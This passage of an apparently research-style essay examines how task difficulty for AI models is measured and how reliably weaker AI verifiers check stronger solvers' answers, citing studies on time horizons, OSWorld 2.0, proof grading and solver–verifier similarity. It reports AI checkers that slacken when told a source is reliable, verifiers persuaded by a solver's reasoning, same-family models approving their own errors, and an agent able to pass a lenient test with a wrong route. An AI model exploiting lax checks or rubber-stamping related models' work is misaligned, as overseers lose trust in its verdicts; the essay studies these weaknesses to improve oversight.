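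The assumption does much less harm to ratings of models. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their fit to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched these abilities better than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. A model's ability depends on its results on every task, so one flat stretch hardly changes it. METR's chart can therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

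At the long end of the scale, there are few tasks to fit a line to. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks take people between one and four hours. BRIDGE's predictions for SWE-bench Verified reach 64 hours, more than twice the length of METR's longest task, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship to stay straight beyond METR's current tasks. Liu and colleagues could easily check much of this by fitting a flexible curve to their own 170 points, which would also show whether the flat stretch appears in the older suite.

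### Quick for people, hard for agents

METR's tasks are mostly programming, and the two kinds of rating agree less well on work done through a graphical interface. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old web portal, using evidence spread across emails, bank records and an earlier report. The agents see the screen through screenshots. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

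XLANG Lab compared each task's human solve time with the average partial score of five models. It called a task hard for agents if that average was below 0.3 and easy if it was above 0.7.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks that are hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks are more often hard for agents, so the two ratings partly agree. But only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes are easy for agents. XLANG Lab concludes that the relationship METR found in software applies only partly to general computer use.

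The figures for short tasks are very uncertain. If the table counts each of the 108 tasks once, its percentages fit only one split, with nine tasks under 30 minutes, 61 between 30 minutes and two hours, and 38 over two hours. Of the nine short tasks, four would be hard for agents, four medium and one easy. With so few tasks, the true share of short tasks that are hard could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

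The categories also depend on the cut-offs, which XLANG Lab calls illustrative. The weakest models it tested earned only about 22% of the partial credit across the whole benchmark, so few tasks could reach an average of 0.7 if the five models averaged included them. A stronger set of models would move many tasks out of the "hard" category without necessarily changing their order. It matters more whether the short tasks that agents fail will still be relatively hard for better models, and we can't tell that from three broad categories.

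The original OSWorld shows how quickly the categories can change. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cited it as an example of easy tasks that defeat AI. People needed a median of about 112 seconds per task, and the best systems scored a little over 40%. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The tasks still take people just as long, so a conversion from human time to difficulty fitted to the earlier models would now be badly wrong for them.

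### Other human measures of difficulty

Nobody has timed people on most short questions, so researchers compare models with other signs of human difficulty. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used six: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. They also used a model-based measure: how low a probability small models assign to the correct answer when trained on increasing amounts of similar data.

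The seven measures correlated fairly weakly with each other, but Llama-2-70B, a large open model of the time, became less accurate as questions got harder by every measure. Both can be true because averages over hundreds of questions reveal relationships that are too weak to rank individual questions reliably. For example, if a human measure had a correlation of 0.2 with difficulty for models, the hardest 30% of questions by that measure would be almost half a standard deviation harder for models than the easiest 30%, enough to lower accuracy visibly. But the measure would put only about 56% of pairs of questions in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

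Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made the comparison using far more models. They were studying whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones, and wanted a measure of difficulty that did not depend on human opinion. They fitted the one-parameter model to public leaderboard results from over 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. The fitted difficulties also worked for newer models outside the leaderboard data, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

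Most of the human measures had little or no positive correlation with these difficulties, and the highest correlation was 0.56. The same measure could correlate positively with difficulty on some questions and negatively on others. *RIDE* (2025) found moderate agreement between the results of 35 models and the difficulty scale of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics.

| Human measure | Questions | Rank correlation with difficulty for models |
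|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.49 |
| Art of Problem Solving scale | Competition mathematics, in *RIDE* | 0.34 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.28 |

A correlation of 0.34 in *RIDE* means the two ratings order roughly 62% of pairs the same way. The correlation was 0.52 when *RIDE* used the models' average failure rate instead of a fitted difficulty, so the result also depends on how one measures difficulty for models.

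Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is difficult for models differs from what people consider hard. Their results support a narrower claim, because answer length is a poor guide to how hard a question is for people too, and school grade can't separate questions within the same year. A fair test would compare the models' difficulties with the success rates or solve times of people who attempted the same questions. Each correlation also covers a single set of fairly similar questions, and even solve time predicts success much less well within a narrow range.

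Solve time predicted failure well in *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models on questions from several fields without letting them write out any reasoning. Each doubling of the estimated human time raised the log-odds of failure by a median of 1.03, enough to turn a 50% success rate into 26%. This slope is far steeper than the one for workplace tasks. Doubling the number of tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used on a question raised the log-odds of failure by only 0.64. *Think Fast* takes this as evidence that human time separates hard questions from easy ones better than token counts do. That may be right, but the slopes alone don't prove it, because if token counts vary more between questions than human times do, each doubling will matter less even when the two measures predict failure equally well.

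The disagreement extends to grading. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that mark short written answers, found that the questions human markers disagree on aren't reliably the ones that models mark badly. Human markers tend to disagree when the marking scheme is vague, while a model may mark an answer wrongly because of a child's spelling.

### Where the disagreement comes from

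Some work takes people a long time only because they read and type slowly. As Epoch AI notes, AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Such a task has a long solve time but low difficulty, and a fairly weak model may be able to do it. Length matters much more when later steps depend on earlier ones. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, which excludes tasks that are long only because of repetition, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes.

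Memorised material has a similar effect. If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, the question becomes easier for that model but takes people as long as before. If a weak model memorised it, the weakest-solver rating may drop to the bottom of the list. Hase and colleagues used questions from four public datasets and could not rule out that these were in their models' training data. They recommend using private questions or ones written after the training data ends.

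Perception and timing have the opposite effect, making some tasks that are easy for people hard for agents. One booking task in *OSWORLD 2.0* has a pop-up that keeps moving across the screen. A person closes it easily, but an agent takes a screenshot and decides where to click, and by then the button has moved. Poor aim may also contribute to the very short time horizons for computer use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions inaccurate mouse clicks, which the creators of the original OSWorld had found in 75% of failed attempts. But horizons were just as short on WebArena, where agents read the underlying code of web pages, so poor aim can't be the whole explanation.

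Missing context can make a task harder for models than its solve time suggests. In another *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent is processing purchase orders when a chat message changes the rules, and a later message corrects the budget and the list of suppliers. Agents often carry on under the old rules. METR's tasks contain little of this, and METR warns that they are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. The good agreement on METR's tasks may therefore be close to the best case.

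Faulty tests affect the ratings in different ways. A test that rejects correct work raises the task's rated difficulty and may leave it with no weakest solver. The solve time needn't change, because METR can use an estimate instead. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks, although a broken test is only one possible reason. Tests can also be too lenient. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where the test checks only the places along the way. An agent could pass by submitting a driving route, which would make the task seem easier for models than it is.

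## Rating the demand of checking

Solve time, item difficulty and the weakest solver all have counterparts for checking. Each counterpart has to rate a problem together with a proposed answer, because two answers to the same problem can differ greatly in how hard they are to judge.

### One problem, many answers

In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model write mathematics problems. One was to count the divisors of 10! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10) that are perfect squares. Since $10! = 2^8 \times 3^4 \times 5^2 \times 7$, and a square contains each prime an even number of times, there are five choices for the power of 2, three for 3, two for 5 and one for 7, which gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 30.

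Suppose one solver answers "none, because 10! isn't a perfect square". A verifier can reject this without solving the problem, since 4 is a square and divides 10!. A second solver uses the right method but counts seven factors of 2, forgetting that 8 contains three of them, and gets 24. The verifier has to recount the factors to find this mistake. To approve a correct solution, it has to check every step, because any step could contain a similar mistake.

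A single checking rating for the problem would average over these cases, so it would depend on which answers were sampled. It could also make a verifier that catches only crude errors appear able to catch hidden ones.

### Timing reviewers

The counterpart of solve time is the time a skilled reviewer needs to reach a correct verdict. METR's rule of averaging only the successful attempts doesn't work well here, because a reviewer who approves everything after a minute is right whenever the answer is correct. Researchers can prevent lucky verdicts on wrong answers by requiring the reviewer to point to the error. A correct answer has no error to point to, so the reviewer has to decide when to stop looking.

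Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If the answer contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find it. With $\kappa = 5$, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes and a 95% chance in 15. For a better-hidden error with $\kappa = 50$, a 95% chance takes two and a half hours. The value of $\kappa$ could therefore serve as the rating for a wrong answer.

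The time needed to check a correct answer depends on how sure the reviewer wants to be. A reviewer who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of an error with $\kappa = 5$, and finds nothing in 15 minutes, should lower that estimate to about 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 30 minutes in total.

The demand of checking also depends on how much the reviewer trusts the solver. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. He tested only one model, and people may behave differently, but anyone timing human reviewers should control what the reviewers believe about the source of the answers.

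Very little data exists on how long people take to check work compared with doing it. The best comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version, or 27% as long. But experts reported the first time themselves, while software recorded the second. Elsewhere the paper gives the average time to do these tasks as 9.5 hours, which would lower the share to 19%. The reviewers were also ranking two or more pieces of work against each other, and nobody established whether their verdicts were correct.

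The other evidence covers either checking time alone or a single case. Pandit and colleagues report that their annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a model's olympiad proof and 63 minutes to review the grading, with up to four hours for the longest, but nobody timed people solving the same problems. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI-assisted solution to a problem in machine-learning theory that had been open for nearly 15 years. People took longer to review the argument than to produce it with the models, but reviewing it was still far less work than proving the result from scratch.

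*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that review time depends on how novel the claim is, what evidence is available and what the reviewer already knows. Therefore, no one can estimate it from the length of the answer.

### Fitting difficulty to verdicts

For checking, the response table has one row per verifier and one column per problem–answer pair, and each cell records whether the verdict was right. A verifier that understands nothing will still be right about half the time if it guesses, so the usual formula needs a guessing parameter, $c$:

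$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) applies this three-parameter model to human annotators and defines $c$ as the chance that an annotator with very low ability is right by guessing. This chance is usually one divided by the number of options, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), so it is 0.5 for a yes-or-no verdict. A verifier whose ability equals the difficulty is then right 75% of the time, halfway between the guessing rate and 100%.

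Leaving out the guessing parameter makes weak verifiers look much better than they are. Suppose a verifier is right 60% of the time about a particular answer, and the discrimination is 1. Without the parameter, its estimated ability would be about 0.4 above the answer's difficulty. With $c = 0.5$, the same result means that the verifier recognises the correct verdict only 20% of the time and guesses otherwise, so its estimated ability is about 1.4 below the difficulty.

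The formula also shows why crude and hidden errors need separate ratings. Suppose models M1 to M5 have checking abilities from −2 to 2, and one problem has two wrong answers, a crude one with a difficulty of −2 and a well-hidden one with a difficulty of 1:

| Verifier | Rejects the crude error | Rejects the hidden error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 75% | 52% | 64% |
| M2 | 87% | 56% | 71% |
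| M3 | 94% | 63% | 79% |
| M4 | 98% | 75% | 86% |
| M5 | 99% | 87% | 93% |

If the operator requires a detection rate of 80%, M2 is good enough for crude errors, but only M5 is for hidden ones. An evaluator who rated the two kinds together would choose M4, which misses a quarter of the hidden errors.

Real verifiers that can't judge an answer usually favour one verdict when they guess. Suppose a verifier recognises the correct verdict with probability $k$, and otherwise accepts the answer with probability $g$. It is right about correct answers with probability $k + (1-k)g$, and about wrong ones with probability $k + (1-k)(1-g)$. The average of the two, its balanced accuracy, is $k + (1-k)/2$ whatever the value of $g$, so guessing adds as much to balanced accuracy as a coin toss would. If $g$ is close to 1, however, nearly all of that gain comes from correct answers.

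In Pandit and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct proof steps and rejected only 14% of wrong ones. If correct and wrong steps are equally recognisable, $k$ is about 12% and $g$ about 98%. A formula that assumes a floor of 50% cannot fit a success rate of 14% at any difficulty. One solution is to use separate guessing parameters for correct and wrong answers. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) does something similar by giving fake words a nonzero guessing parameter in a vocabulary test where people decide whether a string is a real English word.

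A persuasive wrong answer can also make verifiers do worse than guessing. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models grade students' science answers with one of five labels, and estimated the difficulty of grading each answer. On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, the models reported in detail were right between 2% and 17% of the time, compared with 20% for picking labels at random. These scores are low partly because the hardest answers are the ones that these models most often got wrong. But difficulties estimated from two halves of the models correlated at about 0.79, so bad luck isn't the main reason. The models also had a reference answer, which made their task easier than a true verifier's.

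Researchers have to score the verdicts against a trusted label, not the majority's view. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that panels of AI judges can agree confidently for the same wrong reason. The majority was wrong on 23% of items in a dataset of exam questions. A difficulty rating based on agreement would treat an error that fools every verifier as easy to judge. The paper's model also gives each judge its own bias, which for a yes-or-no verifier would be its tendency to accept.

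Some studies apply IRT to AI judges without measuring how hard an answer is to check. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), the items are variants of the prompt and the estimated trait is the quality of the answer, so the estimated difficulties are those of the prompts.

### The weakest verifier

An evaluator can also look for the lowest-ranked verifier that reaches a stated balanced accuracy, such as 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so it can't be calculated from a single answer. The evaluator needs a group of answers to the same problem, for example 20 correct solutions and 20 with errors that are about equally hard to spot. Solutions with obvious errors go in a separate group.

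A model can also pass by luck here. With five correct and five wrong answers to judge, random guessing scores at least 80% about 5% of the time, but with 20 of each it almost never would.

The weakest verifier also depends on whether it judges whole proofs or individual steps. In Pandit and colleagues' study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, at its highest reasoning effort, had a balanced accuracy of 84% on whole proofs but 75% on individual steps. That is below an 80% bar for steps, which GPT-5-Mini just cleared at 81%. At low effort, the harmonic mean of gpt-oss-20B's two rates on steps fell from 71% to 60%, and a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort verdicts didn't noticeably help. As with solvers, each level of effort needs its own entry in the list.

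Balanced accuracy may be the wrong standard when correct answers are rare and valuable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers research problems where AI systems produce more candidate solutions than experts can read. It limits the share of correct solutions that the verifier may reject, to 5% in its main tests, and aims for the highest possible error-detection rate within that limit.

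How capable a model must be to verify a piece of work may have little to do with how hard human reviewers find it to verify. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), eight people and 17 open models rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. A rating counted as hard when scores were far from those predicted by the summary's overall quality and the raters' strictness. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models had a rank correlation of only 0.09. Models had more trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with the article, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent. However, the measure reflects disagreement rather than wrong verdicts, and noise in the scores from so few people lowers the correlation. The models were also all small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The result is therefore a reason to test whether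 review time predicts model performance, but it doesn't rule that out.

### When checking is easier

Checking is much easier than doing when a quick test can catch any error. To factor 8,633 by hand, a person might try one prime after another before reaching 89 × 97, but checking that answer takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors is practically impossible, though a computer can still check them in a split second. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that internet security depends on this gap.

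A completed Sudoku passes if it keeps the given digits and each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Calculus has a similar test. Another problem in Lai and colleagues' paper is to integrate

$$\frac{\sin(\ln|x|) - \cos(\ln|x|)}{x^2}$$

The answer, $-\sin(\ln|x|)/x$, is hard to find, but anyone who knows the quotient rule can confirm it by differentiating. Lai and colleagues have a computer algebra program do this. In all these cases the same procedure exposes both crude and subtle errors, so different answers to the same problem are almost equally demanding to check. For general mathematics, where no such procedure exists, Lai and colleagues use a language model as the judge, which they accept is less reliable.

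Some claims are easy to check only if the solver supplies a certificate, which is extra information that shortens the check. Suppose a solver must maximize $x + y$ subject to $x + 2y \le 4$ and $3x + y \le 6$, and claims that the maximum is 2.8, at $x = 1.6$ and $y = 1.2$. The verifier can quickly confirm that this point obeys both limits, but confirming that no other point does better is harder. The solver can supply the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5 as a certificate. Multiplying the first limit by 2/5 and the second by 1/5, then adding the results, gives $x + y \le 2.8$, which proves that no allowed point does better.

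Harder optimisation problems need much longer certificates. *KAYROS* (2026), a report on software that plans delivery routes, used an external checker to verify the routes and heavy computation, with audits, to certify that some were optimal. The team still released invalid claims of optimality and later had to retract them. It can therefore be very demanding to check that a route is optimal, even when it is easy to check that the route works.

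### When checking isn't easier

Wei writes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly check whether it works. A layperson can quickly spot obvious faults, such as a page that doesn't load, but won't notice that the site stores passwords insecurely. Finding that fault could take a security expert days.

Long proofs have the same problem at every step. No quick test covers the whole argument, so the verifier has to follow all of it, and missing one error is enough to approve an invalid proof. False alarms also add up. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently, will reject about a third of correct 20-step proofs.

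In other cases the verifier lacks the evidence. If a report says that a company's revenue rose by 12%, a very capable model can't confirm this without the accounts, while a weak model could confirm it by reading them. Wei gives the example of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers can be spread across hundreds of websites, where a verifier can often confirm a proposed answer with a direct search. Without the search tool, the verifier loses most of this advantage. A checking rating therefore has to state which sources and tools the verifier had.

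With open-ended work, people may not agree on what a correct verdict is. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. If each comparison has a right answer, and two experts are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, each would be right about 82% of the time. A perfect verifier would then agree with a single expert only about 82% of the time, so nobody could use one expert's verdicts to show that a verifier meets a 90% standard.

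### A test on frontier proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit and colleagues, October 2025) is a benchmark for checking long proofs, which are a hard case for verifiers. It contains 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 problems from recent olympiads. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The three models were usually better at grading their own steps than at writing them, so Pandit and colleagues infer that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as frontier solvers to identify errors reliably.

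A verifier can judge most steps correctly and still approve the proof's fatal mistake. In a ten-step proof whose only error is in the last step, a verifier that approves everything is right about 90% of the steps and wrong about the proof. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 proofs were fully correct, which makes it possible to calculate how far an operator could trust the proofs that each verifier accepts:

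| Verifier | Steps judged correctly | Flawed proofs rejected | First error named | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 94% | 63% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 78% | 77% | 40% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 59% | 26% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 20% | 12% | 25% |
| Approves everything | 58% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged three-quarters of the steps correctly, but most of the proofs it accepted were flawed. Even GPT-5, which rejected 94% of flawed proofs when it labelled every step, named the first wrong step in only 63% of them when asked for it directly. Rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason is enough for a yes-or-no verdict but not for repairing the proof. It also suggests that some of the correct rejections were lucky.

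The comparison between solving and checking also had each model grade its own proofs, so it provides little evidence about weaker verifiers. Pandit and colleagues observe that the verifiers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that checking may require a baseline solving ability. The best evidence for their more hopeful inference comes from gpt-oss-20B, whose balanced accuracy on whole proofs was within two percentage points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But they don't report how well gpt-oss-20B solves these problems, and about half of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

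## Where weaker verifiers start to fail

To find where a weak verifier starts to fail, researchers have to vary the problem, the solver and the verifier separately. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge answers from all 15, on 4,444 problems whose correct answers the verifiers didn't see.

Fourteen of the models are open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other is GPT-4o. The problems are 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 questions that test reasoning about short texts or graduate science. For each model and problem, Zhou and colleagues chose eight of the 64 sampled answers, four of them wrong where possible. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

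### Harder problems and stronger solvers

Verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by the models' average pass rate, and in all three fields the share of correct answers accepted rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. The share of errors caught showed no clear trend overall, but two Qwen3 models that reason at length before judging also caught more errors on easier problems. Most leading models now reason this way, so harder problems may well lower both rates for them.

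The solver's strength mattered far more for error detection. When checking mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the stronger solver's errors didn't simply come from harder problems.

In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the solver has to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, which covers 26 of the 36 cases. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly, but then added the odd sums and concluded that the sum is always even. When checking this answer, Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right probability. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but did everything else correctly and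 got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the problem when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

Across almost 99,000 wrong answers, stronger solvers made fewer surface errors, such as contradictions, arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers. The two main patterns also held when Zhou and colleagues used a larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and when they tried two other prompts.

The fall from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of solver strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, whereas Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. Shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because detection fell as solvers got stronger for nearly every verifier.

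Faulty answer keys may also contribute. If 3% of the keys are wrong and a strong solver disagrees with the key on 10% of problems, up to 30% of its "wrong" answers could be right. A good verifier would accept them. For a weak solver that disagrees with the key half the time, the figure is at most 6%. Requiring a wrong answer from every solver makes this worse, because a problem with a faulty key almost always meets that condition.

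A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On problems with average pass rates between 40% and 50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's solving ability. On mathematics problems with pass rates between 10% and 30%, it levelled off at about 65%, and in the other two fields it hardly rose. On the easiest problems, solving ability no longer separated better verifiers from worse ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 percentage points.

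### Solving the problem again and comparing

Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate, which explains why they reject correct answers to hard problems. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved. The bags end up with the same contents if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, counted only the exact ball Alice had moved, calculated the probability as 1/5 (even on that reading it would be 1/6) and rejected the correct answer.

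A verifier that did nothing else would accept correct answers at its own pass rate, $v$, and wrong ones only when it made the same mistake. A simple model, which is an illustration and not Zhou and colleagues' own, shows what this would mean for a problem with seven plausible wrong answers:

| Verifier's pass rate | Verifier's mistakes | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
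|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Spread evenly over the seven | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| 60% | Spread evenly over the seven | 60% | 94% | 77% |
| 30% | One tempting answer, 60% of the time | 30% | 40% | 35% |

The last row assumes that the solver gave the tempting answer. If the mistakes are spread out, doubling the verifier's pass rate doubles the share of correct answers it accepts but hardly changes the share of wrong answers it detects. This matches the pattern Zhou and colleagues found for difficulty. Detection depends much more on whether the solver and verifier tend to make the same mistake, which can happen on easy problems as well as hard ones.

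When there are few options, this strategy can do worse than tossing a coin. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and, if its mistakes are evenly spread, half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues explain balanced accuracies below 50% on hard reasoning questions this way.

They also had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's verdicts for mistakes in solving the problem. It found one in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. GPT-4o therefore made many of its false rejections, but probably not most, because it compared the solver's answer with a wrong answer of its own. Some of the mistakes may also concern the rules of the question. One item states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because nothing in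 the text rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B found the solver's reasoning mostly correct but insisted on "no", which is the correct answer in biology.

The model also overestimates how much a better verifier helps on hard problems. If mistakes are evenly spread, raising the verifier's pass rate from 40% to 60% should raise its balanced accuracy from 66% to 77%. On mathematics problems with average pass rates between 20% and 30%, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%.

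The most important omission is that verifiers read the candidate's reasoning and can be persuaded by it, as Qwen2.5-72B was by GPT-4o's answer about the primes. Suppose the verifier goes along with the candidate with probability $q$ and otherwise solves the problem again. Its two rates become

$$\text{acceptance} = q + (1-q)v, \qquad \text{detection} = (1-q)(1-w)$$

where $w$ is the chance of making the same mistake. For the verifier in the second row of the table, a detection rate of 68% requires $q$ to be about 28%, and a rate of 17% requires about 82%. Its acceptance rates would then be 71% and 93%. Zhou and colleagues found acceptance mostly above 70% and close to 100% for the strongest solvers, so persuasion could account for both rates. This is only a plausible fit, since nobody has measured $q$.

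### What an accepted answer is worth

An operator mainly wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct, which statisticians call precision. Let $s$ be the solver's pass rate, $a$ the verifier's correct-answer acceptance rate and $d$ its error-detection rate. A share $sa$ of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-s)(1-d)$ is wrong and accepted, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)(1-d)}$$

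Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from two solvers, one with a pass rate of 40% and the other with 80%. If its error-detection rates are the two that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, the results per 100 answers are:

| | Weaker solver | Stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before checking | 40 | 80 |
| Error-detection rate | 68% | 17% |
| Correct answers accepted | 36 | 72 |
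| Wrong answers accepted | 19 | 17 |
| Precision | 65% | 81% |

Checking raises precision by 25 percentage points for the weaker solver but only one for the stronger solver. The stronger solver makes a third as many errors, but almost as many get past the verifier. Its smaller room for improvement explains only part of the difference, because if the verifier caught 68% of its errors, as it does for the weaker solver, precision would be 92%.

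Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the solver's pass rate. They use it to predict how much accuracy improves when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Across 144 solver–verifier pairs, the gain correlated well with the actual improvement, especially when solvers had up to ten attempts.

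But the formula can overstate the improvement, because more attempts don't help on problems the solver never gets right. Suppose a solver always succeeds at half the problems and always fails at the rest. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 68% of wrong ones, precision is 74%. If the solver retries until the verifier accepts an answer, though, half its final answers are still wrong. The operator gets the benefit only by leaving rejected problems unanswered or passing them to someone else.

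Zhou and colleagues measured precision separately for each problem and then averaged across problems, which avoids this error. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference shrank to 2.5 points, so a good verifier can make up for much of a solver's weakness.

They also compared GPT-4o with a far smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B. The two were about equally useful on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from strong solvers, but in all these cases checking with either one added at most about 10 points. Similar results from a weak and a strong verifier therefore don't show that the weak one is reliable, because both may be missing the same errors.

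### Verifiers that resemble the solver

Lu and colleagues studied whether verifiers do worse when they resemble the solver. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using 21 of them as verifiers in the main experiments. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in another family. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

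Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly by comparing numerical summaries of the solutions that two models wrote to the same problems. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Solver strength could have explained this, since strong models tend to write similar correct solutions and make errors that are hard to catch. But the result also held for another measure, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the verifier, after they removed the average differences between solvers.

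The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some of the pairs labeled as different families are related. This probably makes the measured advantage of an unrelated verifier too small.

Models that check their work while solving may also gain less from checking it again. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more from judging their own answers. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the phrases are a crude sign of checking and the families differ in other ways.

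Verifiers were also more useful for sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. Someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it by reading the answer, and confirming a matrix multiplication normally means redoing it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a similar distinction within science questions. A verifier can detect that one step doesn't follow from another without subject knowledge, but it needs that knowledge to catch a solver's confident factual error.

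### Olympiad proofs since early 2025

Proof verifiers have improved quickly. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, April 2025) tested whether five models could tell correct from wrong solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek R1 accepted 48% of the correct solutions and 43% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. OpenAI's o1 did worse than guessing, accepting 31% of the correct solutions and 39% of the wrong ones. When the models had to choose between a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the best one chose correctly 57% of the time.

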